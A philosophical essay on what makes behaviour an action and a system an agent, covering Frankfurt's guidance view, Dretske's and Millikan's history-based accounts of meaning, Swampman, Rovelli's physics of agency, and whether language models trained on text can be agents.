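In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it occurs, not because of what caused it. Behaviour is purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for anything that would throw it off course. When the pupils widen in dim light, the movement is purposive in this sense, but it isn't an action, because the person doesn't guide it.

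Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci adds that guidance has to be a passive form of control. If controlling were itself something the agent did, defining action in terms of control would be circular.

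The example supports the *capacity for exchange* reading, though more clearly for output than for input. The driver does nothing to the car but presumably watches the road. A driver with closed eyes would still have working brakes but would not know when to use them, and so could hardly intervene effectively. On a perfectly familiar road, watching might provide no new information, as with the animal that had learned the tides, but the driver would still need to perceive the road well enough to notice if something unexpected happened.

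*Agentially Controlled Action* makes this point against Frankfurt. It claims that a driver who lets her thoughts drift to an argument at work is no longer in control, even if she could still take the wheel. On its account, control consists of many small, actual interventions, such as directing attention and deciding from moment to moment to leave the car alone.

It uses breathing as its main counterexample to the view that being able to intervene in a movement is enough to make it an action. Sensors in the body track gases in the blood and send signals to the brainstem, which adjusts the muscles of the chest. A person can take over at any time, and does so when short of breath. If the ability to intervene were enough, every ordinary breath would be an action, including those of a sleeper who would wake and breathe deliberately if something went wrong.

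Defenders of the capacity view have replied that nobody can stop breathing for good, so our control over breathing is too limited to count. *Agentially Controlled Action* responds that a determined person could suppress automatic swallowing or deliberately manage their posture for as long as they liked, yet automatic swallowing and posture adjustments are not normally actions. This is a persuasive objection to the claim that a capacity to intervene is sufficient for action, but it leaves open whether that capacity is necessary.

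Breathing is also a problem for the view that feedback is what makes something an action. The brainstem continually receives information and corrects the muscles, yet ordinary breathing happens in a person without being the person's action. *Agentially Controlled Action* replaces feedback with attention and decisions, which don't have to concern anything outside the agent. When Alice multiplied her number in her head, she had to keep her mind on the task, but she took in no more information about the number. The proposal therefore supports requiring current activity by the agent, which is different from requiring current exchange with the environment.

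### Movements too quick to correct

Some movements, called *ballistic*, end before feedback can correct them. Suppose a person flicks a switch with a finger movement lasting 80 milliseconds, and anything she sees or feels takes 150 milliseconds to change what her muscles do. Flicking a switch is clearly an action, so the example is a problem for Bishop if he requires sustained feedback in every action. It is also a problem for Frankfurt, because the person cannot intervene during those 80 milliseconds.

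Di Nucci's example of a gunman raises the same difficulty. Nobody can correct a bullet in flight, but people do shoot others intentionally. If control required the power to intervene until the last moment, no one could intentionally kill with a gun.

One reply is that a person guides the movement by preparing it. Before her finger moves, she selects a direction, a force and a moment, and she can still cancel the movement. The cliff diver likewise determines the take-off, then falls much as anyone would. On this view, an agent may guide a movement in advance, using information it already has.

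This reply conflicts with the idea that guidance is something beyond a movement's causes, because preparation is one of those causes. A defender also has to explain why the climber's murderous thought, which came before his hands opened, didn't prepare that movement. A proposal by Markus Schlosser, which Di Nucci discusses, suggests an answer. Schlosser holds that the content of an intention must explain why this type of movement occurred and not another. If the person with the switch had meant to flick it up instead of down, her finger would have gone up. But the climber might have shaken and dropped the rope even if he had thought of cutting it instead.

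Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that people act intentionally without representing every part of what they do. Someone who kicks a ball makes many leg movements that aren't represented in any intention. Di Nucci takes this objection seriously, and also questions Schlosser's assumption that a movement caused through nervousness can't depend on the content of the intention. Tännsjö's objection is manageable, since a person's plan can determine where the ball should go while the body controls the details. Di Nucci's doubt shows that the test needs care, because a frightening plan might produce a different tremor from a mild one. The prepared flick differs from the tremor because changing the plan changes the flick *in the way the plan specifies*.

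An investigator could look for this dependence by intervention, much as Ay and Polani do. They study the dependence between the environment and the system, whereas here it would be between the plan and the movement. This dependence doesn't require any information to arrive during the movement. Someone who thinks agency requires current exchange with the environment might object that the flick belongs to a longer action, in which the person checks whether the light has come on and tries again if it hasn't. That is often true, but if she left the room without looking, she would still have flicked the switch.

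### A plan carried out in isolation

A flick is over almost at once, so it may seem to count as an action only because the person could respond a moment later. To rule out that explanation, imagine a pianist who is playing a long piece from memory when an illness takes away all her senses, including her sense of where her hands are. Her mind and the nerves to her muscles still work. She notices the silence and decides to carry on. A real pianist's errors would soon accumulate, as the numb-handed man's did, so suppose also that her stored commands are accurate enough for her to finish the piece.

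On Davidson's theory, the pianist would count as acting, since her playing results from her reasons in the ordinary way. Theories based on capacities differ on whether she is acting. If guidance means being able to compensate for outside interference, she has lost it, because she would go on playing in the air if someone pushed the piano aside. But *Agentially Controlled Action* describes other versions, by Yair Levy and Helen Steward, that emphasise the power to stop. For Levy, an agent must have the capacity and opportunity to stop or continue a movement intentionally. The pianist has both, since she can pause, slow down or change to another piece whenever she decides to.

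Philosophers who agree that action requires a capacity to intervene can still disagree about what the agent must be able to respond to. If she must be able to respond to her surroundings, the pianist stopped acting when her senses failed. If it is enough that she can respond to her own decisions, she is acting until the last note. The second view fits the case better, because she chose to go on, can stop, and is trying to play the piece, even though she can no longer find out whether she is succeeding.

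Now suppose that she can't stop either. Once she has decided to continue, the commands run to the end like a recording. The case then resembles flicking a switch. She did something by starting it, but it is less clear that she is still doing something ten minutes later. In *Unavoidable Actions*, Capes defends the possibility of actions that the agent could not avoid, so her inability to avoid the later notes may not settle the matter.

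In 1969, Frankfurt described a man who does something for his own reasons while another person waits, unnoticed, to force him to do it if he shows any sign of choosing differently. Frankfurt concluded that the man could be responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's later view that action is behavior the agent guides. If Di Nucci is right, anyone who accepts the 1969 example has a reason to doubt that action always requires the power to intervene.

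Whether the pianist is playing is also a different question from whether she is still an agent. A person under anaesthetic does not stop being an agent, and almost nobody would say the pianist has stopped being one if her senses will return tomorrow. If they never return, she can still compose music, do sums and decide what to think about next, all for reasons and without new information from outside.

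The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues gives a more divided result, because it makes a system an agent with respect to a particular coupling with its environment. The pianist can no longer regulate her contact with the piano in response to what happens as she plays. Her body still regulates its exchange of gases with the air to stay alive. It is uncertain whether that makes her an agent with respect to breathing, because Barandiaran and colleagues require the system as a whole to do the regulating and leave the status of reflexes open.

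If a bacterium permanently lost its receptors and its motors then turned at random until it starved, neither its surroundings nor any plan of its own could change how it swam. It would still be alive, and its movements would sometimes bring it food, but it would no longer be regulating anything by moving. A capacity for exchange with the surroundings is therefore more plausible as a requirement for agency in simple organisms than in a person who can revise her plans without outside input. The harder issue for the pianist is where her plans came from, since she learned the piece when she could still hear it.

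### Information that an agent produces

Philosophers of guidance ask what information an agent must receive or be able to receive, while Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, asks about the information an agent generates. An agent that picks one of N alternatives generates log₂ N bits, because its choice settles which of N possible futures occurs. The pianist who chooses one of eight pieces generates 3 bits, whether or not she can hear the result.

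According to Rovelli, an agent can have alternatives even though the laws of nature govern it, because agency depends on how we describe events. The agent is where a description stops tracing physical links. For example, air warms when it is compressed, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives the air down a mountainside. For someone interested only in the air, either the person or the wind can be the agent. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an *external agent* in this broad sense. A person deciding whether to open a door is an *independent agent*, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

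In large-scale, or *macroscopic*, terms, the world has a single history up to an independent agent's choice and several possible futures after it. This is compatible with determinism because many different arrangements of particles fit the same large-scale description, and small differences among them can lead to different results.

Rovelli argues that the new information must come from an increase in entropy, and illustrates this with a simple model. A warm body, the "agent", occasionally touches one of N parts of a cooler "world". Each contact passes some heat to that part, which stays warmer than the others for a while. Before the contact nobody could tell which part it would be, and afterwards anybody can measure it. The number of alternatives has a limit:

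log₂ N < C × (t/τ) × (T_agent − T_world) / T_world

Here C is the agent's heat capacity in units of Boltzmann's constant, t is the average time between contacts, and τ is the time the agent takes to cool. Suppose t is a thousandth of τ and the agent is 10% warmer than the world in absolute temperature. A choice between two alternatives then requires a heat capacity above 10,000 units, and a choice among 1,024 requires ten times as much. The agent cannot choose at all if it is at the same temperature as the world.

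The same physics explains why agents affect the future and not the past, since heat flows from the warm body to the cool one. It also makes agency a counterpart of memory, with the system leaving a trace on the world instead of the other way around. Both need an initial imbalance and a lasting trace.

The model shows that a system can put information into the world without taking any in. But nothing in the model senses, remembers or has a purpose, so the warm body is an agent only in a very thin sense. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) classes Rovelli's notion of agency as weak, contrasts it with strong notions such as the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's, and places its own in between.

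The number of bits also depends on what the observer leaves out. If the description omits the pianist's plan, her choice among eight pieces yields 3 bits. It yields none for a listener who has seen the programme, although the pianist plays the same notes for the same reasons. Rovelli accepts a similar result for a chess computer. Its rules and the position explain its move, so the choice is an ordinary transition from one large-scale state to another, and the choosing itself produces no entropy. Something can act for its own ends even if its actions are entirely predictable, and a warm body can produce new information without having any ends.

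## Whether the origin of stored information matters

The pianist who keeps playing after losing her senses and the clock that runs in phase with its surroundings both rely on stored information, but only the pianist gained hers by interacting with the world herself. Some philosophers think stored information can be a system's reason for acting only if the system has this kind of history.

### Dretske's learning condition

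Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) begins with a puzzle about a man who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. Nerve impulses and muscle contractions seem to account for every step he takes, so it is unclear what is left for the content of his belief to explain.

Dretske's answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), Dretske defines a *triggering cause* as an event that an effect regularly follows. A *structuring cause* is whatever makes a triggering cause have that effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a house whose garage door opens on warm days. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This sequence explains why the door opened when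 it did, but not why somebody connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. The owner may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

Dretske thought that meaning could be a structuring cause. Suppose a rat is in a cage where pressing a lever produces food, but only while a light is on. A brain state, C, occurs in the rat when the light is on. In Dretske's terms, C *indicates* the light, much as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. At first C has no effect on the rat's paw. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food, and after more such trials C begins to cause the rat to press the lever. If C hadn't indicated the light, the reward wouldn't have connected it to pressing the lever. Dretske concludes that C now has the function of indicating the light and counts as a simple belief that the light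 is on.

Lockery and Stich checked this account against what neuroscientists knew. They found good evidence for brain states that vary with particular stimuli, and for brain regions that produce particular movements when stimulated. They accepted that Dretske had described a kind of representation useful in animal psychology, but considered it a poor model of human thought.

Innate responses don't meet Dretske's condition. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving spots without having to learn that they are flies. Its genes and growth connect the sight to the movement, and would have done so even if the frog had grown up where every dark spot was a speck of soot. Natural selection favoured frogs with this connection because dark spots used to go with flies. But on Dretske's view, selection explains why the world contains frogs with this wiring, not why any particular frog has it. Similarly,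 a choir's rule of admitting only people who can reach a high C explains why all its singers can reach the note, but not how any of them became able to. So what the frog's state indicates doesn't explain why this frog flicks its tongue, and the frog isn't acting for a reason.

A critic can reply that the frog has its genes only because its ancestors lived long enough to pass them on, and catching flies helped them do so. The choir's entrance rule did not help produce the singers in this way. Dretske's argument therefore depends on whether selection explains the traits of individuals, and philosophers of biology disagree about that.

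Even if Dretske is right, his condition applies to acting for reasons, which agency in the sense used for bacteria doesn't require. The condition also requires less interaction than one might expect. Lockery and Stich extend his analysis to classical conditioning, in which a dog learns that food follows the sound of a bell. The dog learns this by taking in information, and its behavior doesn't affect whether the food comes.

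The food-caching bird is harder to fit into Dretske's account. It hides a seed once and returns for it once, so no reward has yet connected its memory of the hiding place to its flight back. Dretske could say that the bird learned earlier how to use memories of this kind. But if it inherited that skill, it seems he must deny that the bird returns for a reason, even though the bird itself saw where the seed went.

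### Evolution and design

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, replied that evolution and design, as well as learning, can fit inner states to the world. Suppose three animals or machines press a lever whenever a light comes on. One learned to do it, another inherited the response from ancestors that survived because of it, and an engineer built the third to do it. In each, an inner state controls the lever because that state indicates the light. They differ only in whether reward, survival or an engineer's knowledge connected that state to the lever.

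Dretske's answer about the engineer, as Lockery and Stich explain it, is that the structuring cause of the thermostat's wiring involves meaning only because a person with beliefs and goals did the wiring, and those beliefs still need explaining. That is a good reason for someone studying how meaning first arises to set designed systems aside, but it doesn't show that a designed system can't act for reasons once it exists. It also doesn't apply to evolution, which doesn't need a mind at the start.

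Research on animal brains makes it harder to treat learned information as special. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, discuss recordings from 109 neurons of a *C. elegans* worm that experimenters had immobilised. Though the worm got no feedback from movement, its neurons passed through seven distinct patterns, which match forward movement, reversals and turns in freely moving worms. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a largely preconfigured model of the worm's own movements that contains little about the outside world. In mammals, parts of the brain's system for tracking location are active before the animal has any experience of navigating. Action then calibrates this activity and aligns it with the surroundings. If an animal's knowledge of where it is comes partly from its genes and partly from exploring,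 it is hard to see why only the part gained by exploring could give it reasons.

Ruth Millikan also treats evolution as a fully adequate source of content, but she ties content to history more tightly than Dennett does. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argues that an inner state represents whatever had to be true for it to help the systems that use it, on the past occasions that explain why those systems exist today. The frog's signal makes it snap, and snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. The signal therefore means roughly that food is there. It is false when a lead pellet sets it off, and it would still mean food in a laboratory where every dark spot was a pellet.

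Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a signal is about food, flies or just small dark things. Millikan thinks that selection settles the content of such states within fairly narrow limits. She doesn't need a separate theory for learning, because selection also produced animals' learning mechanisms, and what an animal learns gets its function from the function of those mechanisms.

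### A duplicate made by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that tests all these views. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it never learned them in circumstances that could have given them meaning.

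Dretske and Millikan are committed to much the same conclusion about the moment when the replica appears, because learning has not recruited its inner states and no ancestors passed them on. Millikan had already described an accidental double in 1984 and accepted that it would have no beliefs or intentions. She answers the objection that this sounds absurd by saying that her theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, and doesn't have to agree with what people would say about impossibly rare accidents.

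Swampman is a better test of whether agency requires past exchange than the pianist or the clock, because he can see and hear from his first moment and is already engaged in exchange. Suppose he ducks under a branch on his way out of the swamp. He guides the movement as it happens, which is what Frankfurt required of an action. But Davidson's theory of action requires that the movement be caused by a belief and a desire, and he denies that Swampman has either. Davidson's two views together imply that Swampman doesn't duck intentionally, even though he sees the branch and would have stopped if it had moved.

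The verdict also changes oddly over time. Suppose Swampman opens a cupboard that evening and finds the coffee. The next morning he goes straight to the cupboard for coffee and then to the sink for a cup, because since the lightning struck he has been in a state that matches where Davidson left the cups. By Dretske's standard, learning could have given him a belief about the coffee, but he would have none about the cup. A defender can accept this result, but the two states guide his walk in the same way, so the difference between them explains nothing about what he does that morning.

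Others judge such cases by what a system can do now. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects to attributing goals to a thermostat because a single mechanism explains everything it does, so talk of goals adds nothing. He makes this objection without mentioning the thermostat's history. By the same reasoning, goals do help explain a creature's behaviour when it reaches the same result in many ways that share no single mechanism. Swampman passes this test on his first day, since he can get a drink from a tap, a fridge or a neighbour. The frog's snapping, taken alone, probably fails it.

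### Leaving history out

Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore history, and they give two reasons for setting aside accounts of meaning based on natural selection. First, those accounts apply only to things that evolve, so it is unclear what they imply about non-living systems, simple precursors of cells, or organisms that people design. Second, they define meaning by a system's past, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a theory of how a system works in its current environment, whatever its origin. The first objection is weaker against Dennett, whose account also includes learning and design. The second is more a statement of their aim than an argument that history is irrelevant.

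In the earlier example of the frog among pellets, suppose that at any moment a harmful pellet is passing in front of half of the frogs, and a frog snaps only when it sees one. The frogs swallow every pellet. If scrambling broke the match between pellets and snaps, they would swallow only half as many and live longer. The information therefore has a negative viability value and counts as mistaken. But on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach it is information about pellets, because the frogs' states are correlated with pellets. For Millikan, the signal is still about food, and it is false.

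Their measure doesn't necessarily treat a duplicate exactly like the original, even though it doesn't refer to origins. It applies to a distribution of cases, and a single duplicate doesn't determine which distribution to use. Suppose lightning produces a replica of the food-caching bird. The replica's memory points to location A, and the food is at A. Each of the following distributions includes that case.

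| Cases included | Mutual information (bits) | Success before scrambling | Success after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas of many birds with 90% memories, each in its original's forest | 0.531 | 90% | 50% |
| Birds whose memories chance has set, regardless of where the food is | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Exact repeats of this bird in this forest | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The replica has useful stored information in the first row and none in the others, though in every row it is the same bird flying to the same food. Nothing about the bird itself shows which row to use. Choosing the first row also makes the answer depend on history again, since the replicas match their forests only because of what the original birds saw.

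Kolchinsky and Wolpert's more objective method is to choose the distribution in which information would benefit the system most, which they describe as the one the system is "best fit for". This choice doesn't depend on the past, and a bird and its replica work in the same way, so the result would be the same for both. In that distribution, memories that point to A would presumably occur when food is at A. The replica's memory would then have the content "food at A" even if the food were somewhere else, so it could be wrong in much the same way as Millikan's frog. However, the method shows what the bird is equipped to represent, not how closely its memory is related to this particular forest.

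The choice of distribution matters more for a replica that cannot see than for one that can. If the investigator considers forests where visible food may be in either place, a replica with working eyes finds the food wherever it is, however its memory arose. Even so, on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's tentative definition of agency, a bird's degree of agency would depend on which other birds the investigator includes, which seems odd. Applying the definition to how the bird works, rather than to the forest it happens to be in, would remove much of the oddity.

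### Explaining a match and being an agent

When a memory closely matches the world, some past process nearly always caused the match. If food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of each of 100 trees, the chance that a randomly formed memory is right about all of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. If a bird has such a memory, we can infer that it looked, or that someone arranged the trees and the memory to agree. The memory's origin also affects whether it is likely to be right about another tree. If the bird formed its memory by looking, its memory of the hundred-and-first tree is probably right too, but if the memory arose by luck, the chance is one half.

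But none of this shows that history makes the bird an agent. As long as the food stays put, a map of 100 trees that is accurate by luck guides the bird to it as well as a learned map would. History isn't enough for agency either. The fact that somebody looked at the time and set a clock fully explains why the clock matches its surroundings, but the clock doesn't act for goals of its own.

Deriving a condition on agency from the explanation of a match requires a further premise. Dretske's premise is that agents act for reasons, and that a reason's meaning must explain how the agent came to respond as it does. Someone who follows Millikan could argue instead that an agent needs ends, that an end is a kind of biological function, and that functions come from selection. That argument conflicts with the view that self-maintenance supplies an organism's ends. Swampman's heart keeps him alive from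 its first beat, and finding water matters to him that day, although neither his heart nor his thirst was ever selected. Anyone who bases ends on self-maintenance can therefore call him an agent without appealing to past interaction.

### Systems that learn from text

There is a similar disagreement about large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of writing by predicting what comes next. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo et al., 2024) argues that these models lack something living things get by acting. Both have a model that generates predictions, but an organism's model must predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own movements, and its life depends on this. The organism also keeps testing its best guesses by intervening in the world. The article treats this as essential to genuine understanding.

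The example of a lamp and a toy controlled by the same hidden coin toss gives some support to the claim about intervention, because smashing the lamp can show whether it affects the toy, while watching it can't. But written records include the results of many such interventions, so a system that learns from text can learn what other people discovered by intervening.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, replied to the article before it reached its journal issue. They use the same theory, *active inference*, which says that an organism reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses by changing either its model or the world. They point out that a language model's output also changes the world, because people post it on websites, carry out plans it contains and feed it into other software. Passivity is therefore mostly a matter of degree. In their view,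 the models of 2023 lacked a quick way to perceive the effects of their own output, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

Kulveit and colleagues compare training on text to hearing only other people's conversations, with the year, place and speakers changing at random every few minutes. A listener could learn a lot about how the world works without learning where or when they are, like an agent that knows its environment alternates but not which phase it is in. An agent needs some information about the present before it can act on stored information of this sort.

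Many systems built on language models now get such information as they work. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly observe the state of an environment, act on it, process the response and adjust their strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents a set-up in which a language model serves as an agent's policy, using feedback from the environment to choose actions. A program that runs code, reads the error message and tries a different fix can exchange information with its environment, and is doing so while it works. The charge of passivity doesn't apply to it then, however it was trained.

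The charge of passivity still applies to much of the system's training. In their 2026 article, Pezzulo and colleagues call training passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. They acknowledge that an interactive stage may follow, but say it is typically much shorter. Even that stage may use little of what the environment provides. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* reports that earlier work relied mainly on rewards for final outcomes and largely neglected the information in the environment's responses along the way. Pezzulo and colleagues are now more cautious about whether passivity matters. They write that it is unclear whether passive training will meet fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

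*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's inherited contact with the world from its live contact. It discusses Mandelkern and Linzen's character Izzy, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a text screen. His words may refer to real things because other people's words do, but he can't perceive those things, measure them or act on them. Izzy can presumably still decide what to think about, so it is hard to deny that he is an agent. A text-only past therefore doesn't seem to rule out agency by itself, though Izzy also has a living body to maintain.

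Training can supply the kind of history that Dretske and Millikan require. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a model's inner states can refer to things without direct contact with them. On this view, the states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a selection history must have given them the function of carrying that information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) looks for such a history in training where people's ratings of answers help determine the reward. This resembles the rat's training, but the reward depends on what reviewers approve of, so a state might acquire the function of indicating approval rather than truth. Rewarding a model when the code it writes passes a test makes the reward depend on something other than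 opinion.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that adjusting a model's parameters is mechanical optimisation, and that any grasp of meaning the model appears to have comes from the people who wrote its training text. The first objection would apply equally to the rat, whose learning also consists of physical changes in the connections between neurons. The second is harder to answer if the question is who deserves credit for the knowledge. It has less bearing on agency, because a frog inherits its response to flies and a pupil learns most of her history from books, and both are agents.

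The remaining part of the 2024 argument is more about ends than information. An organism's predictions matter to it because it can die. *The Problem of Meaning* similarly argues that the information in a computer means something to its users but not to the computer, and that an artificial agent would need a norm of its own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test gives a rough idea of what that would involve. If someone scrambled what a language model has stored about the world, its answers would get worse, but the program would run just as well for the rest of the day. Over several years its owners would probably shut it down, so the stored information would affect whether it continued to exist, but only because those people care about the answers. More tools and faster feedback would improve the answers, but the answers would still serve the same people's purposes.
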